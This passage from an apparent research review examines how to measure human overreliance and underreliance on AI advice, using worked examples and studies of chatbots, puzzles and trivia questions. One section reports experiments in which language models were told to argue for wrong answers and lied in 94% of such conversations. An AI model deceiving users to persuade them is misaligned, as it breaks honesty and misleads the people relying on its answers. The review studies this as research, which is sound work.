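The 85% overreliance figure overstates how often the AI misled the user, because in 10 of those 17 cases the user had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the AI's. A user who never read the AI's answers would still have an overreliance of 50%.

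Wrong advice led the user to change a right answer to a wrong one on seven questions, and researchers can turn that number into a percentage in more than one way. RSR is calculated over the 10 questions on which only the user was right, and it implies that wrong advice misled the user on 70% of them. The formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same kind of error by all disagreement cases, of which there are 40 here, so it gives an overreliance of 17.5%. Readers can't compare "overreliance" figures from two papers without checking what each paper divided by.

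Schoeffer and colleagues judge overreliance from totals. A user who agrees with an AI more often than the AI is right must be accepting some wrong answers. Here the user agrees on 91 questions and the AI is right on 80, so the user overrelies by this standard too.

The user's final accuracy suggests underreliance, because the user would have got three more answers right by always following the AI. Yet 17 of the user's 23 errors were wrong AI answers that the user accepted, all of which count as overreliance under the traditional view. Guo and colleagues found the same contradiction in published experiments and proposed separating how much people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

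Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test, under which reliance is appropriate only if the final accuracy is higher than both the person's and the AI's alone. The user in the example fails because their final accuracy of 77% is below the AI's 80%. The test suits an organisation deciding whether to keep a person in charge of an automated system, but it is less suitable for someone who would otherwise have answered alone and got 60% right.

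RAIR and RSR should be read together, because a user can get a perfect RAIR by always following the AI and a perfect RSR by always ignoring it. The user in the example followed the AI's advice in 80% of the disagreements where it was right and 70% of those where it was wrong. The advice had a strong effect either way, though the user was a little more willing to accept it when it was right.

Researchers can also use a concurrent design to assess how well users choose which answers to override. The user in the example overrode nine of the AI's answers. The user's final score could have ranged from 71 right answers, if all nine had been right, to 89, if all nine had been wrong. Overriding nine answers at random would give 74.6 on average, so the actual score of 77 was better than chance but worse than overriding nothing. Schoeffer and colleagues use this kind of comparison to separate the quantity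 of reliance from its quality.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than it is wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Participants corrected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance.

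### What happens when the user and the AI agree?

Researchers leave agreement cases out of RAIR and RSR because they can't tell who influenced the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise states that reliance cannot be inferred from these cases. The exclusion is reasonable, but the measures therefore miss one way an AI can do harm. In the example, the AI confirmed the user's mistake on 10 questions. An unsure user who might otherwise have looked up the answer might not do so after the AI confirms it.

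Confidence ratings can detect some effects of advice that leave people's answers unchanged. For example, they can show whether people become surer of a wrong answer after an AI agrees with them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) gave participants 50 prediction tasks with advice from several AIs. It reported RAIR, RSR and accuracy with initial disagreement, and also measured how the advice changed people's confidence.

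When a question has more than two possible answers, a user can switch from one wrong answer to another. For example, a user might think the capital of Australia is Melbourne and switch to Sydney because a chatbot says so, when the capital is Canberra. The switch fraction includes this case, but RAIR and RSR miss it because neither the user nor the AI was right. Such cases could be common, since people ask chatbots many questions with a wide range of possible wrong answers.

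### Measuring what people believe

Counting how often users accept or reject answers doesn't measure how confident they are in the answers they accept. For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people directly how likely they thought an answer was to be right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

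The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. Some saw difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2 had answered. Others saw trivia questions that a small version of GPT-4o had answered in a few words. For each of 40 questions, participants read the model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. They were seldom experts, so they had to judge mostly from the explanation.

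Participants couldn't see the model's own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took that confidence from the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

They then compared people's confidence in the model with the model's own confidence in two ways. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the two match the model's actual accuracy. They measured this match with the expected calibration error. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well the two separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured this separation with the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

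In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. People's calibration error was much higher than the models'. For GPT-3.5, people's error was about 0.29 (29 percentage points), whether or not they rated their knowledge of the topic highly. On the multiple-choice questions, the error was high mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

People were also much worse at discrimination:

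| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People's confidence in the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Given one right and one wrong answer from the same model, people would be more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time. The models' figures are typical, since *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) found values clustered between 0.70 and 0.85 across studies of factual questions. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were right that their explanations mostly did not convey.

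The second experiment, with another 179 people, tested the effects of wording and length. The researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and produced each version at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest replies were about nine words long and gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

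People were more confident when the model sounded surer and when its explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest replies, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference between the two. Both scores are close to chance, partly because the researchers assigned the expressions of confidence regardless of how confident the model actually was.

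Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "not sure" with a low probability. Both gaps were smaller there. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also chose their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. Across these experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People can correctly doubt an answer without knowing a better one. Detecting both the improvement in judgement and its lack of practical benefit requires measuring beliefs as well as decisions.

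The size of the calibration gap depends on the choice of questions. The researchers included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected the accuracy they were used to from chatbots would have seemed overconfident for that reason alone. They also received a flat fee, so they had no financial incentive to estimate carefully. Neither the choice of questions nor the flat fee explains why longer explanations made participants more confident, because the researchers varied the length of the explanations for the same questions.

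*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) asked participants to rate their confidence in the model's response and in their own final answer for each question. Both ratings were higher on average when the model was right. People's judgements therefore contained some information about whether the model was right, but a difference between averages doesn't show how often someone would wrongly accept or reject a particular answer.

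### What trust questionnaires miss

A trust questionnaire usually produces one score for a whole system, so it can't show which answers a person would accept. It also predicts only roughly how many they accept. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on willingness to rely on an AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people agreed with the advice. Scores were also higher among people who used the AI's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence.

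Behaviour can change without any change in reported trust. In the hotel review experiment, participants who saw the influential words highlighted had a RAIR of 39%, compared with 30% for the others. The two groups' average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. The difference in RAIR was only just statistically significant, so it may not be reliable, but a researcher using only the questionnaire would not have seen it.

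### A field without an agreed measure

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments published since 2018 that met their criteria. They excluded studies that measured only trust, accuracy or agreement, so these 22 come from the researchers who take measuring appropriate reliance most seriously. Even among these, ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen reported overreliance and only eight reported underreliance, so it is easier to find evidence that people trust AI too much than that they trust it too little.

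Twenty of the studies asked participants for a first answer, and four used a concurrent design, with two of those four doing both. Seven studies used a simulated AI. Twenty studies relied on lay participants, mostly people recruited online for small payments. Their tasks included identifying birds, approving loans and prescribing drugs, and in about 45% of the studies the task had little to do with what participants knew. Results from lay participants may not carry over to people such as doctors, who have the knowledge to question a wrong prescription and a reason to care about it.

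Most of the experiments also asked participants to choose between fixed options in a single session. Raees and Papangelis found little research on text-writing AI or on how reliance changes as people gain experience with a system.

None of the count-based measures accounts for the effort of checking. A user who looks up every train time in the official timetable could get a perfect RAIR and a perfect RSR while saving no time. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) included a penalty for checking in a test of how language models rely on imperfect partners. In one scenario, the penalty was 0.30 units and checking reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, so the best choice was to skip it. Six of the seven models checked anyway. Scoring people this way would be harder, because experimenters seldom know how much a minute of checking or a wrong answer matters to a particular user.

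## Do people rely too much, or on the wrong answers?

Counting every accepted error as overreliance can misclassify a sensible policy, as with the traveller who followed a usually reliable tool to a wrong train time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this *outcome-graded* reliance and show where it goes wrong. Suppose a bank receives two identical loan applications, an AI gives the same advice on both, and a loan officer follows it both times. If the first borrower repays and the second defaults, then by this measure the officer relied on the AI appropriately for the first application and inappropriately for the second.

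Fok and Weld prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, under which people rely well if they accept advice whenever they can expect it to be better than their own judgement. That expectation depends on what they know. For example, a photographer who has learned that a camera's automatic exposure can be wrong for snow will override it on a ski slope.

Outcome grading can also make the same people seem to rely on an AI both too little and too much. Guo and colleagues noticed this contradiction in experiments where people with the AI's advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

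The earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions shows how this happens. Without advice, the user makes 40 errors, and 10 of them match a wrong answer from the AI. With advice, the user makes 23 errors, and 17 match. If the user always followthe AI, they would make 20 errors, and all of them would match. So as a user gains more from an AI that is more accurate than they are, a larger share of their remaining errors looks like overreliance.

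Guo and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. A user may misjudge how often the AI is right overall, and information about its accuracy might correct this. A user who already knows how often the AI is right may still fail to tell when to follow it, which calls for a different remedy. Their framework separately measures how much each problem worsens decisions.

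### What an ideal user would score

The framework compares the real user with an ideal user who sees each question, the real user's answer and the AI's answer, and must submit one of those answers. The ideal user can't look anything up, but knows how often the real user and the AI are each right on every recognisable kind of question.

In the example, the user and the AI disagreed on 40 questions. Suppose 28 of these were about general knowledge and 12 were about the user's own town. The AI was right on 27 of the general questions but only 3 of the local ones. Since each question has two answers, the user was right on the remaining general question and the remaining 9 local ones.

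The *rational baseline* is the best score anyone could get by always following the same source. Here it is 80, the AI's score. The *rational benchmark* is the score an ideal user would get by choosing case by case. The ideal user follows the AI on general knowledge and keeps their own answers about the town, which gives 27 + 9 right answers. The 50 questions that both sources got right bring the total to 86. Choosing well can therefore add at most six right answers to the baseline.

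The ideal user follows the AI in 28 of the 40 disagreements, or 70%. Guo and colleagues call this the appropriate reliance level and define overreliance as following the AI more often than that. The real user followed it 31 times, or 77.5%, and so overrelied by three questions.

To measure how much those three questions lower the total, the framework sets the number of times the ideal user follows the AI at exactly 31. The ideal user does best by following it on all 28 general questions and any three of the local ones. The AI is right on a quarter of the local questions, so those three yield 0.75 right answers on average. The user's own answers to the other nine yield 6.75. The total is 50 + 27 + 0.75 + 6.75 = 84.5.

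The shortfall from 86 to 77 then splits into two parts, each divided by the six points available:

*reliance loss* = (86 − 84.5)/6 = 0.25

*discrimination loss* = (84.5 − 77)/6 = 1.25

The user lost 1.5 right answers by following the AI slightly too often and 7.5 by following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 1 because the user scored below the baseline. At least six of the seven wrong answers that the user switched to must have been about the town, where the user usually knew better.

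Guo and colleagues measure these losses in points because a user can be far from the appropriate reliance level and still lose few points. If the user and the AI were both guessing, for example, the user would get the same score however often they followed the AI.

Even with this more careful definition, not every overreliant user should rely less, because the "appropriate" level is right only for someone who can tell when to follow the AI. A user who can't tell and picks the cases at random would get 75.5 right answers on average by following the AI in 31 disagreements. Cutting back to the "appropriate" 28 would lower that to 74, while following it in all 40 would raise it to 80.

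The next table compares the user with two others who have the same first answers.

| | Ignores the AI | User in the example | Always follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Best possible score at that level | 60 | 84.5 | 80 |
| Actual score | 60 | 77 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 4.33 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

Discrimination loss is the performance lost by choosing poorly which advice to follow at a given reliance level. The users in the outer columns have none, even though neither tries to tell right advice from wrong, because at 0% or 100% reliance there are no cases to choose between. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that a user has any skill at telling them apart.

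### Skill and leaning

Psychologists have another way to separate the two problems. Signal detection theory distinguishes how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one response or the other. *Beyond AI advice* applies it to disagreements with an AI. Following right advice counts as a hit, and following wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The user in the example has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 70%, which gives

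*d′* = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.70) = 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32

*c* = −½ × [*z*(0.80) + *z*(0.70)] = −0.68

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Sensitivity, *d′*, is zero for someone who follows right and wrong advice equally often. Bias, *c*, is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it. This user has a strong tendency to accept advice and can barely tell right from wrong answers. The ideal user, who follows 27 of the 30 right answers and one of the 10 wrong ones, has a *d′* of 2.56 and no bias.

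A small sample makes *d′* unreliable. If the user had followed six of the 10 wrong answers instead of seven, *d′* would have been 0.59, and with eight it would have been zero. It also becomes infinite when either rate is 0% or 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard correction, which adds half a case to each count and one case to each total.

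They also give the formula for the best amount of caution. Adapted to this example, it says that a user should reject the AI's answer only if the warning signs are more than *β* times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one:

*β* = (*chance the AI is right* / *chance it is wrong*) × (*cost of rejecting a right answer* / *cost of accepting a wrong one*)

The AI was right in 30 of the disagreements and wrong in 10, so *β* is 3 if both kinds of mistake do equal harm, and the user needs fairly strong evidence to override the AI. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a dose of medicine, *β* falls to one third and a slight doubt is enough. A tendency to accept the AI's answers is therefore a fault only when it doesn't fit the odds that the AI is right and the harm each kind of mistake would do.

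*Beyond AI advice* estimated hit and false-alarm rates from ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects such as skin cancer, faked videos and news headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63. These people were nearly as poor at telling right advice from wrong as the user in the example, but they tended to reject the AI's advice, whereas that user tended to accept it.

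That leaning lowered people's accuracy. In every 100 cases, people and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right in about 21 of those. People ended up right in about 17 or 18, so always following the AI would have given them three or four more right answers. Results varied widely around this average, though. People classifying book reviews were right 88% of the time on their own, compared with 84% for the AI, and following it more would not have helped them. The AIs in these experiments also mostly gave only a verdict or a probability, and people may be less resistant to a chatbot that argues for its answer in fluent prose.

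Changing how much people trust an AI does not by itself make them better at choosing which advice to follow. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had participants classify images with advice from a simulated AI that became much less accurate partway through. They told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. These participants did worse than those given neutral instructions, even though scepticism should have helped when the AI made errors.

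### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to data from three earlier experiments, and the main source of loss differed between them.

In the first study, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with different kinds of help from an AI. The AI was right about 87% of the time, while people alone did little better than chance. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, because people's own answers added almost nothing to the AI's. Participants scored below the baseline in every condition that Guo and colleagues examined. An ideal user who followed the AI only as often as participants did would also have scored below it, so choosing cases better could not have made up for following the AI too rarely. Guo and colleagues concluded that the task was poorly suited to studying whether people and an AI together can outperform either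 alone.

Telling participants how accurate the AI was led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, while the reliance loss was similar. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people see when the AI was better than they were. It isn't clear how, since the same figure applied to every review. Perhaps people who knew the figure gave up their weak hunches and kept only strong ones.

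Gagan Bansal and colleagues avoided the first problem by choosing an AI about as accurate as their participants. The re-analysis covers their questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations brought no further improvement overall, raising scores when the AI was right but lowering them when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance.

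The re-analysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this hurt their performance very little. Almost all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These participants therefore needed help telling which of the AI's answers to doubt, and an intervention that lowered their trust across the board would have had little benefit.

In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought their overall use of the AI closer to the right level without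 helping them choose when to use it.

### How much could the user have noticed?

The size of the discrimination loss depends on what the researcher thinks the user could have noticed. In the example, the user could see whether a question was about the town. If the user had had no way to tell the two kinds of question apart, even an ideal user could have done no better than follow the AI every time, and the user's poor choices would have been bad luck. The benchmark would have equalled the baseline at 80, so the gap between them, which is the divisor, would have been zero.

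Researchers can also give the ideal user too much information. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, researchers can't calculate how often the AI is right on cases exactly like a given one. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the experimental data as complete, which in effect lets the ideal user know how each case turned out. In the 100-question example, this would raise the benchmark to 90, since the ideal user would be right whenever either source was. The best score with 31 switches would be 89. Reliance would then account for only one lost answer and discrimination for 12, compared with 1.5 and 7.5 before. The method therefore tends to attribute unavoidable errors to poor discrimination.

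Guo and colleagues knew that this gave an upper limit. They repeated the analysis after sorting similar cases into groups, so that the ideal user knew only how often each source was right within a group. They report that all their conclusions held, including the large discrimination loss on the law school questions. The result for the third experiment is less certain because the appendix seems to contradict the main text on which group had the lower reliance loss.

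Even the more modest ideal user knows error patterns that a real user would have to learn from experience, often with poor feedback. A high discrimination loss therefore shows that useful information was available, but not that an ordinary person could have learned to use it in one session. It also doesn't show what the user misjudged, since someone who wrongly keeps their own answer may underrate the AI or overrate themselves.

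In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to identify information that people didn't use in their decisions. They calculate how much an ideal user could improve on those decisions by also using one more piece of information, such as the subject of the question. A large improvement means the decisions didn't already reflect that information. The method can handle complex material such as written medical reports, but researchers need to know the right answers.

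### First answers and agreement

The framework also requires the user's own first answer. Peters and Scharlau collected it in a separate session, which in their laboratory experiments took place at least a day earlier. This avoids making participants commit to an answer just before they see the advice. But people sometimes change their minds between sessions for reasons unrelated to the AI, and a researcher could mistake this for the AI's influence.

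The ideal user must choose one of two answers, whereas a real user can combine them or think of a third. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the framework unsuitable for numerical estimates. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes a proof that, in any single case, choosing between a person's answer and an AI's can't produce a result better than both. The benchmark of 86 can still beat both the user's 60 and the AI's 80 because it covers many cases, and choosing well in each can produce a better overall result than always using the same source.

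*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a mistake that people can make even when the AI agrees with them, which reliance level does not capture. The paper splits the effect of AI advice into the value of the new information it contains and a penalty for using the advice badly. One source of the penalty is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a user with no prior opinion reads an article and becomes 70% sure of a claim. A chatbot that learned the claim from the same article then agrees. If the user treats this agreement as independent evidence, their confidence would rise to about 84%, although they have learned nothing new.

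In the model, users who treat evidence they share with the AI as separate can do worse with a weak AI than with none when its knowledge overlaps moderately with theirs. If the overlap is large enough, they are always better off either working alone or leaving the decision to the AI. These results are mathematical and assume that people make this mistake. Amin and colleagues cite earlier experiments to support that assumption.

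### The cost of thinking

The framework of Guo and colleagues, like the count-based measures, leaves out effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add it to the calculation. In their model, a user can accept the AI's answer for free or spend effort on solving the problem alone. A rational user accepts when

*chance the AI is right* ≥ *chance the user would be right* − *effort* / (*reward* + *penalty*)

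Suppose a right answer is worth 60 cents to the user, a wrong one costs 40 cents, and working out an answer takes 10 cents' worth of effort. The last term is then 10/(60 + 40), or 0.1, so the user should accept an answer that is 75% likely to be right even if their own would be 84% likely. This is a sensible trade for the user, though Holstein and colleagues call it overreliance. It becomes a problem when the error harms someone else, such as a patient or an employer.

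Their experiment with 180 people suggests that effort influences reliance. When they paid a bonus for correct unaided answers on images where the AI was unsure, participants overrelied less and scored higher. The standard experimental design can hide this influence because participants who must answer first have already made the effort when they see the advice, while chatbot users usually still have to decide whether to make it.

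Checking an answer is also different from solving the problem alone, and may take much less work. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats accepting, checking and solving alone as three separate actions. Its simulated users choose among them based on how reliable they think the AI is, then revise that belief after seeing the outcome. In this model, overreliance spreads as users stop checking answers and accept them instead.

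## How well do people separate right answers from wrong ones?

People accept a chatbot's right answers more often than its wrong ones, but usually not by much. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, from three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most could choose to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It sounded confident and added a short explanation in both cases.

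### Following right and wrong advice

In Study 1, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those who could use it consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. They rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, but still accepted most of the wrong ones.

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those two figures average about 51%, so people solved slightly more puzzles overall with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. The figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, right advice raised accuracy by about 46 percentage points when people asked for it, and wrong advice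 lowered it by about 27.

The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answer was the one most people think of first, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Some of those counted as following the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Shaw and Nave didn't collect first answers, so they can't say how many.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. In 19.7% of cases they overrode it and solved the puzzle, and in the other 7.1% they overrode it but still got the puzzle wrong. Shaw and Nave count every adopted error as surrender. But someone who worked through the explanation and found it convincing gives the same answer as someone who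 copied it without thinking, so the results don't show how much people thought before adopting an error.

Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In Study 1, their average confidence in their answers was 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers as when it was set to give right ones.

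Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, and a value of zero means they cannot tell at all. Shaw and Nave did not publish *d′* values, so those in the table are new calculations from their pooled follow rates.

| Shaw and Nave's experiments | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.6 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.2 |
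| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.2 |

Someone with a sensitivity of 0.6, shown one right and one wrong answer, would pick the right one about two times in three. With a sensitivity of 1.2, they would pick it about four times in five.

These figures are rough. Pooling cautious and trusting people tends to understate how well individuals judge the chatbot. But including people who have already solved a puzzle overstates it, because they will match right advice without relying on it.

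### Time pressure, money and feedback

In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Everyone also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot, and the time limit cut accuracy on it from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under time pressure, right answers from the chatbot helped people a lot and wrong ones hurt them a lot. Those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong.

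The table suggests that people in a hurry lost the little ability they had to tell right advice from wrong, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Shaw and Nave also counted a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, which makes the follow rates harder to interpret.

In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of the right advice. They were therefore better at telling right advice from wrong, since general suspicion would have made them reject more of the right advice too.

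The most likely reason is that they worked harder on the puzzles. Without the chatbot, the same group solved 64.2% of the puzzles, compared with 42.4% in the other group. Anyone who can solve a puzzle can check the chatbot's answer to it. People could not have learned from the feedback which puzzles the chatbot would get wrong, because its errors were random. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Even with both, people solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, far fewer than they solved without it.

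In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback without adding a financial incentive. In four experiments, people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer. The model was right on the first four questions for some people and wrong on all four for others. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer.

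In the third experiment, participants had four conversations with a model before discussing a fifth question, which they had answered correctly and felt about 95% sure of. Some participants saw the correct answer after each of the first four conversations. In that group, the model persuaded 67% of people to give up their right answer if it had been right every time before, but only 21% if it had always been wrong. Participants who received no feedback did not rely less on a model that had always been wrong. It persuaded 48% of them, compared with 38% for a model with a perfect record, a difference small enough to be chance.

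People learned from feedback how reliable the model had been, but not whether its next answer was right. A good record therefore made them more likely to accept an error. In the first experiment, people felt unsure about the last question. After giving four right answers, the model persuaded 96% of people to accept a false answer to this question, although only 24 people were in this group. They had good reason to trust the model, and nothing in the conversation made them doubt it before they accepted the answer.

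### What people know already

Jones and colleagues also pooled the conversations in which people could not have told from a model's record whether it was right. The model persuaded people in these conversations 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. All the participants had first given the opposite answer, so none of them agreed with correct advice because they already knew the answer. These rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.3.

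The gap between how often people accepted true and false advice depended on how confident they were in their first answer. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about one percentage point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. Confident people who were right were the hardest to persuade, though the AI model still changed the minds of about 60% of them. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know are more like the unsure participants, who accepted true and false answers about equally often.

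Conversations could help people who knew something about the subject tell right answers from wrong ones. In the third experiment, people without feedback first discussed questions on which they felt confident. The model persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Other participants saw only a message stating which answer was correct, and they followed it 25% of the time when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Unlike the message, an argument gave people claims they could compare with what they knew, although it also persuaded more people overall.

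The researchers instructed these models to persuade people and allowed them to lie. When arguing for a false answer, the models made false statements in 94% of conversations. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions and may correct its mistakes when a user objects. The results are therefore better evidence of how people handle deliberately misleading advice than of how often they accept everyday errors.

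### When all the advice is wrong

Users who doubt a model's answer can also decline to give one themselves. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always invent an answer.

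In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Study 2 also measured confidence. Some of its participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining.

| Study 2 | Declined | Right | Wrong | Average confidence |
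|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 55% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 89% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 46% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 81% | 73.5 |

Without money at stake, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence was two and a half times as high. Some of them must have given up right answers they would have found on their own. Putting money at stake made people consult the AI a little less and answer more accurately, but hardly affected how often they declined.

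In Study 3, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question and did not ask about confidence. This time, the payments raised the share of questions that people declined from 32% to 41% without AI, and from 2% to 8% with it. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as summaries often do in search engines. People with AI declined 1% of the questions without payments and 7% with them, compared with 35% and 39% for people without AI. People with AI therefore declined fewer questions even when they hadn't chosen to ask it.

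Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting the chatbot's advice was not sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that. If a chatbot is usually right about films, it is reasonable to accept its answers, even if doing so fails on six questions that researchers chose for that purpose.

They also suggest that people need less certainty before they answer when they see a fluent reply. The confidence ratings offer a simpler explanation, which is that people mistakenly believed the AI. With equal rewards and penalties, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI put their chance at about 74% on average, so answering made sense given what they believed. People without AI were only 38% confident on average but still answered 79% of the questions, so many of them seem to have answered too readily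 as well. Under the payments in Study 2, people without AI would have lost about 1.3 cents per question on average and people with it about 6.4 cents, so both groups would have done better by declining every question.

An experiment in which nearly all the advice is wrong can't measure calibration or discrimination. If two people each accept 90% of wrong answers, one might also accept 90% of right answers, and so be unable to tell right from wrong, while the other accepts 99% of right answers and has a sensitivity of about 1.0. They would look the same in this experiment because they would see few or no right answers. The experiment's results show that people will confidently adopt wrong answers, but not whether they would have treated right answers differently.

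### Do people know how well they did?

People may also misjudge work they have done with an AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people 20 reasoning questions from the LSAT and required them to send ChatGPT at least one message about each. Any errors in ChatGPT's answers were its own, not planted by the researchers.

Participants using ChatGPT got 13.0 questions right on average, compared with 9.5 in an earlier study of people working alone, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. They also thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right by itself, when it actually averaged 13.7. They may therefore have overestimated their own scores partly because they overestimated ChatGPT. Asked an open question about how they had used it, 59% described relying on it heavily, for example by copying in the questions and not examining the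 replies.

Participants' confidence in a single answer was only slightly informative about whether it was right. Confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones, and the area under the ROC curve was 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

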